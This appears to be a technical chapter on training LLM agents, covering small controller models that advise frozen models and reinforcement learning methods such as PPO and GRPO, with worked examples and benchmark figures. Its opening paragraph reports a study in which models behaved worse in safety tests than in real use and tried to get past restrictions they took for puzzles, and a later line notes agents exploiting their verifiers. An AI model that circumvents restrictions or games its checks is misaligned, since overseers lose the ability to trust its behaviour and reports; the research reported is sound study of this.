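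Tests may misrepresent how often this behaviour happens. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its behaviour substantially, and telling it a false purpose made its behaviour worse. A model that thinks a restriction is part of a puzzle may try to get past it, even if it would stop at the same restriction in a customer's system. Developers therefore need to check trajectories from ordinary use as well as test scores.

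## Adding a trained controller to a frozen model

Prompts, tool descriptions and stopping rules all change an agent's behaviour without changing the model's weights. Training could change it more, but most developers can't train the strongest models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer them only as a service. They can instead train a small model, called a controller, that advises or directs the large one while the large one stays frozen.

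Developers train a separate controller mainly because they lack access to the large model's weights. This is also cheaper than training the large model, since they can train a controller with a few billion parameters on a single machine. Because many controllers produce ordinary text, a developer can often keep the controller when a better large model comes out.

### WebShop and ALFWorld

The early studies of controllers relied on two simulated environments, the same ones in which ReAct's written thoughts had helped most. For the first, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built the shop from Amazon's product pages and paid people to write 12,087 shopping requests. The agent can type a search or click a button, and the attempt ends when it clicks "Buy". A program then scores the purchase:

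r = type match × (matching attributes + matching options + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

One request is for black-and-blue sneakers with soft soles, suitable for rain and under $90. It specifies two attributes (waterproof and soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit. A red pair that meets the other three requirements scores 0.75. Only a score of 1 counts as a success, and the best agent in the original study succeeded 28.7% of the time.

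The text game in *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) has six kinds of household chore, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The agent types commands like `go to desk 1` and gets back a line or two of description. There are 3,553 training tasks and 134 test tasks, which are set in rooms that don't appear in training.

Their own agent, BUTLER, was trained with DAgger, a form of imitation learning that Ross and Bagnell helped develop after the racing-game experiment. In DAgger, the expert also shows the learner what to do in situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. BUTLER still tended to repeat failed commands. The game displays only "Nothing happens" after a failed command, which doesn't indicate what to change.

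### Suggestions in AutoGPT's prompt

In June 2023 Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, used agents like these as advisers to AutoGPT. For ALFWorld they took BUTLER's text component. For WebShop they took a pair of small models, one that writes search queries and one that chooses among buttons. Each AutoGPT step then went as follows:

1. The adviser proposes its most likely action, or its five most likely, for the current page or room.
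2. The harness adds the proposals to the prompt, with the instruction "Please use this suggestion as a reference and make your own judgement."
3. The large model picks a command, which need not be one of the proposals, and the loop continues as usual.

Yang and colleagues tested this on the first 50 WebShop requests and on all 134 ALFWorld test games. The figures are success rates.

| Model | WebShop, no suggestions | One suggestion | Five suggestions | ALFWorld, no suggestions | One suggestion |
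|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24% | 30% | 32% | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 20% | 23% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| Claude (2023) | 14% | 24% | 22% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| The adviser alone | 22.7% | – | – | 30.6% | – |

With five suggestions from the adviser, GPT-4 did better in the shop than either did alone. It could also reject poor advice. When a user wanted pink hair towels for under $20, the adviser suggested going back to the search page, but GPT-4 clicked a $4.99 pair that fit the request.

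But 24% and 32% of 50 tasks are 12 and 16 successes, a difference of four. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 50 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 50) ≈ 0.089

which gives a 95% interval from about −10 to +26 points. Both versions did the same 50 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more precise. Even in the best case, though, where the suggestions rescued four tasks and spoiled none, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125). The 32% is also an average of two runs, while GPT-4 without suggestions had only one. On ALFWorld the gain was again four tasks, from 65 games to 69, with an interval of roughly −9 to +15 points. The improvement in the shop is plausible, since all three models improved there, but the study is too small to establish its size.

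The adviser seems to have helped GPT-4 reach the checkout within its limit of 20 steps per request more than it helped it choose the right product. GPT-4 bought something in 68% of tasks without suggestions and in 86% with five suggestions. The share of its purchases that were right rose only from 35.3% to 37.2%. If that share had stayed at 35.3%, the extra purchases alone would have raised the success rate to 30.4%.

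GPT-3.5's drop on ALFWorld, from ten games to four, is also small enough to be chance, but the transcripts suggest a cause. The adviser often got stuck, and in one game it sent the command `go to shelf 12` dozens of times in a row. GPT-4 chose a different action from the one suggested 85% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 77% of the time. But GPT-3.5 fell into the repetition more easily and failed some tasks that it could complete without advice.

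As a control, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 one random suggestion per step in the shop. Its success rate fell from 12% to 6%, and it bought something in 44% of tasks, down from 86%. So the suggestions helped because of their content, not just because the prompt contained one. They did not run this control with GPT-4.

This adviser learned by imitating demonstrations before it was connected to AutoGPT, so its training did not depend on whether its suggestions helped GPT-4. RL can reward an adviser for suggestions that help.

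### Training the model that writes the lessons

One RL version grew out of *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a method that involves no training. After each failed attempt, a language model writes a lesson, and the harness puts up to three of these lessons in the prompt for later attempts. A verifier decides whether an attempt has failed.

In one ALFWorld game, the task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug from desk 1, went to desk 2, and tried twice to use a lamp that wasn't there. The lesson was that the lamp was on desk 1 and that the agent should go there first. On its second attempt, the agent succeeded in three commands.

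With GPT-3, this agent completed 130 of the 134 games within 12 attempts. Without lessons, retrying stopped helping after about six attempts. The lessons did not help on WebShop, and Shinn and colleagues ended that experiment after four attempts without improvement. In their programming tests, a weaker open model solved 26% of the problems with or without lessons.

A lesson helps only if it identifies the actual mistake, and a model with no training in the task often just retells the failed attempt. Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Retroformer*, therefore trained the writer of the lessons, a 7-billion-parameter model, while GPT-3 or GPT-4 carried out the tasks with frozen weights. In the terms of a decision process:

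- **State:** the record of the failed attempt and its score.
- **Action:** the entire written lesson.
- **Reward:** the change in score from one attempt to the next, Gᵢ₊₁ − Gᵢ.
- **Algorithm:** proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL method that keeps each update small.

The frozen model counts as part of the environment here. It takes the lesson as input and produces a new attempt, and training requires only the scores of the old and new attempts.

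In one example, GPT-3 had to name the Teen Titans spin-off series in which a certain actress had voiced characters. It answered "Teen Titans and Teen Titans Go!", but only the second is the spin-off. The score measures word overlap. Not counting "and", three of the answer's five words match, and they cover all three words of the correct title, so the score is 2 × 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 + 1) = 0.75. The reward for a lesson that leads to the exact title next time is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Before training, the controller's lesson mostly repeated the steps that had failed. After training, the lesson was to concentrate on the spin-off.

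| With frozen GPT-4 | HotpotQA, 100 questions | ALFWorld, 134 games | WebShop, 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no retries | 40% | 77.6% | 42% |
| Reflexion, four retries | 52% | 85.1% | 44% |
| Retroformer, four retries | 54% | 100% | 46% |

The gain over untrained lessons is large only on ALFWorld, at 20 games. The other two gains are two tasks each. Training took little data, with 523 sample lessons for ALFWorld and 3,383 for HotpotQA, and adjusted at most 2.25 million added parameters. Using the method is more demanding, since an agent may need five attempts at a task. It also requires a reliable signal of failure and a task that can be restarted from the beginning, so it can't redo an order that the agent has already placed.

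As the ReAct row shows, GPT-4 completed 77.6% of the 134 games with a ReAct prompt, compared with 48.5% of the same games inside AutoGPT. This 29-point difference is about ten times the gain from the adviser's suggestions, although the two harnesses differed in several ways, including the examples in their prompts.

### Advice before the answer

In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an adviser for the first attempt as well. The adviser's state is the task and, in longer jobs, the large model's recent actions and observations. Its action is written advice, and its reward is the score of what the large model then produces. They trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones.

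Every training attempt includes a call to the large model, so the calls add up. With 200 examples, 20 passes through them and eight attempts at each, training takes

200 × 20 × 8 = 32,000 calls

Asawa and colleagues estimated that training an adviser with a leading model would cost thousands of dollars, so they trained it with a cheap model and then used it with an expensive one. An adviser trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on tax calculations from 67.2% to 85.6%, though the test had only 25 problems. Another, trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash, cut the average number of steps Gemini 3 Pro needed for software repairs from 31.7 to 26.3, without lowering the share of problems solved.

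### Multiplying probability by value

A controller can also leave the prompt alone and change how the harness selects an action. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, did this with a kitchen robot at Google. Their frozen language model, PaLM, could rank sensible next steps for a request, but it had no information about what was in the room. The system, SayCan, had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description, and chose the one with the highest product:

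next skill = argmax p(skill | request, earlier skills) × V(state, skill)

Here p is the probability PaLM gives to the skill's description, and V is a learned estimate of the chance that the robot can carry out that skill now. V uses the robot's camera image as the state. The reward was 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward equals the probability of success. The researchers trained V by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the reward plus the estimate for the next moment.

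Suppose someone has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. The numbers are invented.

| Skill | PaLM's probability | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 |

PaLM alone would pick up a sponge that isn't there. The product favours looking for one first.

Over 101 requests, the robot chose a correct series of skills 84% of the time, against 67% without V. The difference was largest (64% against 18%) for 11 requests that depended on the current situation, such as whether the robot was already holding the can. If V is wrongly close to zero for the right skill, the robot can't choose that skill, much as a web agent can't click a link that is missing from its shortlist. Ahn and colleagues traced 35% of the errors to V and 65% to the language model.

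The method needs a list of possible actions short enough for the language model to score every entry at every step. It also needs access to those scores and enough experience to train V. A robot with a few hundred skills fits these conditions better than a web agent, which encounters different buttons on every page and can type any search query.

### Trained orchestrators

Like the main agent in Claude Code, an orchestrator delegates work, but developers train it specifically for that job. Its state is the task and the results so far. Its action is to choose the next model, tool or sub-agent and, in many systems, to write the instructions for the one it chooses.

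*Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (2025) calls its central policy Puppeteer because it selects which agent acts next. The paper reports that the trained system had a higher average score than the alternatives on every task tested, and that a mixture of models did better than one model filling every role.

*ToolOrchestra* (2025), from NVIDIA, gives the clearest figures. Its orchestrator has 8 billion parameters and is trained with a reward for correct results, low cost, and use of the tools the user prefers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it scored 37.1%, against 35.1% for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient. The efficiency gain is more useful than the small lead in score. Because the orchestrator can pass questions to other models, the score reflects the whole system.

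*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) shows how little RL such a model may receive. Its 4-billion-parameter orchestrator was first trained to imitate 4,470 successful trajectories, chosen where possible to include recoveries from tool failures. It then received 50 steps of GRPO on maths problems. Each step used 16 problems with eight attempts at each, for a total of about 6,400 attempts. The researchers had removed problems that a larger model solved in all or none of eight tries, because GRPO learns from differences in score between attempts at the same problem.

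The largest published example is the agent swarm in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Moonshot used Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning to train it to run up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps, and the next version, K2.6, reaches 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. These figures are Moonshot's own limits for the product and don't measure how much the training improved its results. A single final score is also harder to learn from when a hundred sub-agents may share it.

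Zhang divides the orchestrator's work into deciding when to create a sub-agent, which agent to give a job, how the agents communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop. As of May 2026, none of the 84 works in the survey had an explicit RL method for stopping. In *E³-Orch* (2026), from August, the orchestrator does decide when to stop, since after each round of delegated work it either sets a new intermediate goal or gives the final answer. It also receives a profile of each available agent's abilities, tools and price, so a developer can add an agent without redesigning the system.

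An orchestrator can also be built without RL. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator learns by imitation to write each sub-agent's instructions and select its context, tools and model. *SkillOrchestra* (2026) avoids the expense of RL by building a handbook that records which skills tasks require and how well each agent performs them. The orchestrator consults this handbook when it delegates.

### When a controller is worth adding

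A controller helps most when it has learned something that the large model can't work out from the prompt. Asawa and colleagues invented users with undisclosed preferences, such as how long a review should be, and rewarded the adviser for how well the result suited each user. With trained advisers, GPT-5 earned at least 85% of the possible reward on these tasks, compared with 40% to 60% with the best fixed prompts. A stronger model would still need such an adviser, because it couldn't work out a particular user's undisclosed preferences from general ability alone.

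An adviser that supplies general knowledge, by contrast, can help a stronger model less. An adviser for translating Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 on a 100-point measure of similarity to a reference translation. The same adviser raised GPT-5's score only from 46.2 to 47.8, because GPT-5 already did most of what the adviser had learned to explain. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, an adviser for GPT-4o mini made no significant difference. The tax adviser, however, added 18 points to GPT-5.2's accuracy and only 12 to that of the weaker model it had trained with. Developers therefore have to test each new model with and without the adviser.

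Bad advice can make the large model less accurate than it is alone. Before training, the tax adviser lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%; after training, it raised accuracy to 76.8%. One precaution is to let the large model answer first and then ask the adviser for corrections, which Asawa and colleagues found worked better on complex tasks. Developers should also compare the full system with the large model alone, using the same total time and tokens for each, since the second model adds to both.

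Researchers who train a controller should also test a simpler one. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) used PPO to train a policy that chose among four agents for writing chip designs. The system behaved much the same when a conventional planner made the choices, which suggests that the specialised agents and repeated checking contributed more than the trained policy. Some of the test problems had also appeared in the policy's training, so even its apparent gains may partly be due to memorisation.

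A developer who has the large model's weights will usually achieve more by training them directly. Asawa and colleagues compared the two approaches on Kalamang, using an open 7-billion-parameter model that scored 31.2 without help. A 3-billion-parameter adviser raised the score to 39.0, while RL on the model itself raised it to 42.4. The adviser thus achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training, and it left the larger model's other abilities unchanged, which direct training can't guarantee.

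## Training the model's own decisions by reinforcement learning

Developers who have an agent's weights can apply RL to the model that chooses the searches, clicks and commands, rather than to a separate model that advises it. Fine-tuning on recorded tool calls also changes those weights, but Hu and colleagues point out that fixed examples are often not enough to teach a model to explore, recover from errors or adapt over a long task. RL lets the model practice these skills, but it requires thousands of attempts and a reliable way to score them.

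### The training cycle

A typical run goes through six stages:

1. Developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations, so that it produces valid tool calls and succeeds at least occasionally.
2. They build environments, each with a starting state, a set of tools and a verifier.
3. The model attempts each task several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
4. The verifier scores every attempt.
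5. An update to the weights makes the actions in the better attempts more likely.
6. Developers drop tasks that the model now always solves or still never solves, add others, and return to the third stage.

In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) used about 55,000 demonstrations for the first stage, partly to keep rewards from collapsing early in RL. They then needed only 1,000 difficult search tasks for RL. Without demonstrations, a small model may succeed too rarely to learn much. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) found that the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 4.1% of ALFWorld's household chores from a prompt alone. If every chore were equally hard, all eight attempts in a group would fail 72% of the time (0.959⁸).

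The environment has to reset exactly, because attempts at the same task must start from the same state to be comparable. It also has to run in many copies at once. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes a typical academic run on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each update uses 16 tasks with eight attempts at each, and training lasts for 250 updates:

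16 × 8 × 250 = 32,000 attempts

In ALFWorld, each attempt can take up to 50 steps, so the simulator may have to process 1.6 million actions during training. The operators of real shops and government websites would not let an untrained agent take that many actions, which is why so much of this research uses simulations.

The mix of tasks also affects what a model learns. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, built a game in which a shopper refers to an item ambiguously, such as "that jacket". The agent can ask about one attribute at a time, such as the brand or the price, or name an item and end the game. Of 11,082 training games made from real dialogues, only 162 needed exactly three questions. The researchers created 18,600 more games by changing the possible items in real ones so that one, two or three questions were necessary. Adding these games to the demonstrations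 raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy from 71% to 88% on a sample of games needing two or more questions.

### Which tokens the update changes

A trajectory's probability depends on both the policy and the world. Leaving aside the starting state, it is the product over all steps of

π(aₜ | cₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The weights θ appear only in the policy's terms, since changing the model doesn't change how a search engine answers a given query. The gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the weights, therefore contains only the tokens that the model wrote:

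∇J(θ) = E[ Σ mᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ], summed over every token i in the trajectory

The mask mᵢ is 1 for the model's own tokens, including its thoughts, and 0 for text from tools. The advantage Aᵢ measures how much better the attempt, or this part of it, went than expected. Training makes the token more likely in the same context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the oldest version of the method, REINFORCE, the advantage is the attempt's reward minus a baseline such as the average reward (Zhang and colleagues).

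Loss masking means leaving the tool text out of the sum. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens of thoughts and queries and receives 5,000 tokens of search results. Without the mask, 96% of the terms in the sum would train the model to reproduce web pages. After a successful attempt, it would become more likely to write search results itself, much as BabyAGI made up San Francisco's temperature. Masked results remain in the context, so they still influence the tokens that follow.

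### PPO and GRPO

An update that is too large can ruin a policy, because the attempts came from the old weights and give little information about a very different model. PPO limits this with the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the new weights and its probability under the old ones. For each token it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip keeps the ratio within the given range and ε is often 0.2. If a token from a good attempt had a probability of 0.10, raising it to 0.12 earns credit, but raising it further earns no more until the agent has collected new attempts. For a bad attempt, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 0.08. *TSR* (2026) uses a ratio for each whole turn instead of each token, with the same kind of clipping.

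PPO usually gets its advantages from a value model, or critic, a second network that predicts the reward still to come. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, found that a full-depth critic took up just over a quarter of the time in each training step on ALFWorld and WebShop. Keeping only two of its 28 layers cut that to about 4%, and the agents did slightly better.

GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic. It samples a group of G attempts at the same task and compares each reward with the group's average:

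Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / SD(R₁, …, R_G)

The policy then maximises

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) ] − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens the model wrote in attempt i. The last term penalizes moving away from a reference model, usually the one from the start of RL, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by |yᵢ| spreads an attempt's advantage over its tokens, so each token in a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens is discouraged a tenth as strongly as it would be in one of 1,000. This can make long, rambling failures hard to train away.

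Suppose an agent succeeds in three of eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each failure has (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. Other groups of eight give these values:

| Successes | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
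|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The group uses as much computation as any other, but its rewards don't change how the model acts. Developers therefore filter out such groups and sample more tasks to replace them.

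Dividing by the standard deviation also gives unusual results a lot of weight. A single success counts about twice as much as each success when there are three. Feng and colleagues warn that this can give very easy and very hard tasks too much influence, and they tried leaving the division out. With their own method, described below, leaving it out raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on WebShop from 72.8% to 75.2% but made little difference on ALFWorld overall.

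### Which of fifty actions earned the reward?

An ALFWorld attempt can run to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens, and plain GRPO gives all the model's tokens the same advantage. If the agent opens ten wrong drawers before it finds the mug, a final success reinforces all ten mistakes. The same mistakes also occur in failed attempts, so they average out over enough attempts, but a group of eight attempts is a small sample.

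Rewards for individual steps do not fully solve this. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO scores every step by the attempt's total reward minus an estimate of the reward expected at the start. If the agent earns half a point for finding a file and then does nothing useful, the later steps still share the credit for that half point. Comparing the rewards that follow a step with the reward expected from that point on would give a better score.

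**A value model for each turn.** A critic can supply that expectation. Suppose it estimates a 40% chance of success before the agent opens a page and 70% afterwards. With no discounting, opening the page earns

0 + 0.70 − 0.40 = +0.30

even though the actual reward is many steps away. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, trained such a critic on whole turns and used its estimates to train the policy token by token. Judging turns means passing the reward back over perhaps 20 decisions instead of thousands of tokens. The critic can also learn from old attempts, whereas PPO discards them. In a guessing game with the small model GPT-2, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach a level that took PPO more than 100,000.

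Khebour and Krishnaswamy later compared an adapted version of ArCHer with GRPO, starting both from the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. ArCHer earned an average reward of 0.918 and GRPO 0.926, a difference well within the variation between runs. Neither beat the model they started from, which had scored 0.938 by imitating a near-perfect strategy. ArCHer used about 18,000 actions in the environment, against 58,000 for GRPO, but took 5.2 hours of computing, compared with 3.5 for GRPO. ArCHer is therefore more attractive when the environment is slow or expensive.

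**Comparing actions from the same state.** Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, needs no critic. Attempts at the same task often pass through identical states, such as the same page of search results, so the harness can group the actions taken there and compare what followed. In their WebShop example, one agent clicks the second item, finds it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. Another agent clicks "Next Page" from the same results and fails. If each step of delay reduces the reward by 5%, the returns are:

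| Action on the results page | Steps until the reward | Return | Advantage over the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 1 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Second item | 3 | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Next page | Never | 0 | −0.60 |

GiGPO adds this advantage to the ordinary one for the whole attempt. Finding the repeated states and doing the arithmetic took about half a second in a six-minute training cycle. The method's weakness is its reliance on matching states. More than 65% of states recurred in ALFWorld, but on a live website, a changed advertisement could make two otherwise identical pages count as different. Where no states match, the method reduces to GRPO.

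**Extra sampling after a tool call.** Another option is to sample new continuations from the middle of an attempt. Doing this at every turn quickly becomes impractical. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) calculates that G samples per turn over K turns require Gᴷ⁻¹ trajectories, which is 4,096 for eight samples and five turns.

Dong and colleagues' method, ARPO, branches only where the model is unsure. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the next token:

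H = − Σ p log p, summed over all possible tokens

Entropy over the next token is zero when one token is certain and high when many are about equally likely. It rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool call, and rose more after search results than after Python output. ARPO starts with some complete attempts and adds branches after tool calls where entropy has risen enough. If one branch succeeds and another fails, the tokens they share get roughly the average of their advantages, while the tokens after the split get different ones. Branches also reuse the earlier tool calls, and in one comparison ARPO made about half as many calls as GRPO during training.

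These are the main comparisons with plain GRPO. The figures are success rates or average scores in per cent, except in the first row, which gives the average reward.

| Method | Test | GRPO | The method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArCHer, adapted | Asking which item a shopper means | 0.926 | 0.918 | Khebour and Krishnaswamy |
| PPO with a value for each turn | Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, reward only at the end | 28.7 | 78.1 | Chen and colleagues |
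| PPO with a value for each turn | ScienceWorld, simulated science tasks | 38.1 | 50.7 | Chen and colleagues |
| GiGPO | ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.2 | Feng and colleagues |
| GiGPO | WebShop | 66.1 | 75.2 | Feng and colleagues |
| GiGPO | Sokoban, rewards along the way | 60.9 | 47.7 | Chen and colleagues |
| ARPO | Ten maths and knowledge tests, Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 55.3 | Dong and colleagues |
| ARPO | GAIA, questions that need research, Qwen3 14B | 36.9 | 43.7 | Dong and colleagues |

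Most of these figures come from researchers testing their own methods on tasks they chose. Chen and colleagues tested each trained Sokoban model three times but trained it only once, so their figures don't show how much results vary between training runs. Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained each method five times, and one of the five GRPO runs went wrong. Assigning credit to individual turns helps most when attempts are long and the only reward comes at the end, but no method is best on every task.

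### What to reward

Rewarding only the final result leaves the agent free to find its own route, but in a long task it may give no signal for thousands of attempts. Rewards for individual steps supply the missing signal. In Chen and colleagues' Sokoban tests, step rewards raised GRPO's success rate from 28.7% to 60.9%. PPO with a value for each turn improved only from 78.1% to 78.7%, presumably because its critic already provided much of the same information.

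Step rewards can also lead the agent away from the goal. In WebShop, an agent could collect many partial scores for near misses, such as the red sneakers in the earlier example, without ever buying the right item. Chen and colleagues avoided this by giving a positive task reward only for complete success. Even then, the version with the best average score was not the one that completed the most purchases.

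Dong and colleagues give a badly formatted attempt a reward of −1, a wrong answer 0, and a right or partly right answer its accuracy score, plus a bonus of 0.1 if the agent used both search and Python. The bonus encourages the agent to combine tools, but it also rewards an extra call when one tool would have been enough.

Other developers charge for calls. Khebour and Krishnaswamy gave +1 for naming the right item, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each question, so the average reward is

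2 × accuracy − 1 − 0.1 × questions

A question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. This builds the earlier stopping rule into training, so the model no longer has to work out the penalty for a step from its prompt.

It is difficult to choose the size of the penalty. Suppose an agent needs five searches to have a 40% chance of solving a hard task, success gives a reward of 1, and each search reduces the reward by 0.1. The expected reward is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the best policy is to give up without searching. GRPO can also exaggerate a small penalty. If four attempts all succeed and their rewards after penalties are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. One extra search then affects the advantage as much as the difference between success and failure does in a group where half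 the attempts fail.

OTC, the best-known method of this kind, adds a penalty for tool use to the RL objective to remove redundant calls without losing accuracy (*Toward Efficient Agents* (2026)). *AdaTIR* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that OTC consistently lost accuracy on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in one case by 14.2%. OTC's code is not public, which makes this comparison hard to check. AdaTIR adjusts the reward to the difficulty of each problem. It made 44.4% fewer calls than a baseline with no tool-use penalty and scored 6.6 points higher on a 2024 maths competition, a difference of only about two of the 30 problems.

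### How training fails

A policy can collapse into repeating one pattern and stop trying anything else. Zihan Wang and colleagues described this in *RAGEN* (2025), where they used GRPO and PPO to train agents that take many turns. Their models began to repeat the same reasoning, the rewards within a group suddenly became almost identical, and the gradient spiked. Such a collapse is hard to reverse with GRPO because when the rewards in a group are identical, every advantage is zero.

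Khebour and Krishnaswamy's failed GRPO run shows a milder form. After about 8,000 training games, the model stopped asking second questions. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the games that needed two or more. Most training games needed at most one question, so the habit was usually harmless and the average reward fell only to 0.881. A developer watching only that average could easily have missed the problem. ArCHer reports a worse failure in early trials. Without an initial period in which only the critic learned, the model began repeating tokens within a few cycles.

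RL can also reduce repetition. Feng and colleagues counted how often attempts at the same task visited the same state in ALFWorld. Early in training, 5.6% of the groups of matching states had at least 50 visits, mostly because agents were looping or trying invalid actions. That share fell to 3.1% after 75 cycles. But *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) treats repeated actions and loops as a problem in RL-trained agents. Developers can detect a collapse early by tracking the variation in rewards and actions along with the average reward.

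Attempts can be slow and vary in length, since one question may need a single search and another thirty. If 127 of 128 attempts finish in two minutes and the last takes twenty, much of the hardware sits idle for 18 minutes before the update. Limiting the number of steps shortens the wait but cuts off the long attempts that the agent most needs to learn from.

Asynchronous training avoids the wait by updating the model while slow attempts are still running. Those attempts then come partly from older weights, and the more the model has changed, the less they reflect its current behaviour. GRPO also needs the whole group to finish before it can calculate an average. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper that Chen and colleagues cite, uses a value model instead of a group average, so an attempt does not have to wait for others at the same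 task.

**Noisy verifiers.** RL reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, and the verifier's mistakes matter most on hard tasks. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts and the verifier wrongly passes 2% of the failures, about two thirds of the rewarded attempts are failures. In a group of eight with no real success, a single false pass gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in GRPO for a group of that size.

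Verifiers also reject good answers. Dong and colleagues scored answers during training by their word overlap with a reference, so "city of Paris" scores only 0.5 if the reference is "Paris". Such errors do less harm when they affect all the attempts in a group equally, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. They do more harm when the verifier gives higher scores to one style of answer, because the model can then raise its reward by changing its wording. Agents that learn to exploit their tests are a particular problem in software work.

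### New abilities or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it succeed more often at tasks it can already solve. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL on maths, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often solved more tasks. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models more likely to produce some of the solutions they could already find, and less likely to produce others.

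A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten tasks. After RL, it has a 90% chance on eight of them and no chance on the other two.

| | Average with one attempt | Average with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5% | 99.4% |
| After RL | 72% | 80% |

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA countered in *ProRL* (2025) that most RL runs were too short. After over 2,000 training steps on a wide range of tasks, their model solved some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) questioned the measurement, because a model with hundreds of attempts at a maths problem can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models kept their lead over the original ones.

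These experiments mostly involved single answers, and there is less evidence on agents. Feng and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate on ALFWorld from 4.1% to 86.1%. This doesn't necessarily show a new ability, because if the original model had a 4.1% chance at every chore, it would complete 88% of them at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.959⁵⁰). It completed none of the chores that involved placing two objects, while the trained model completed 79.5% of them, but a test with few attempts can't distinguish a success rate of zero from one of a few per cent. Dong and colleagues gave their agents several attempts, and the trained Qwen3 14B rose from 43.7% on GAIA with one attempt to 61.2% with five. They did not report the same curve for the untrained model, so their results don't settle whether training added a new ability.

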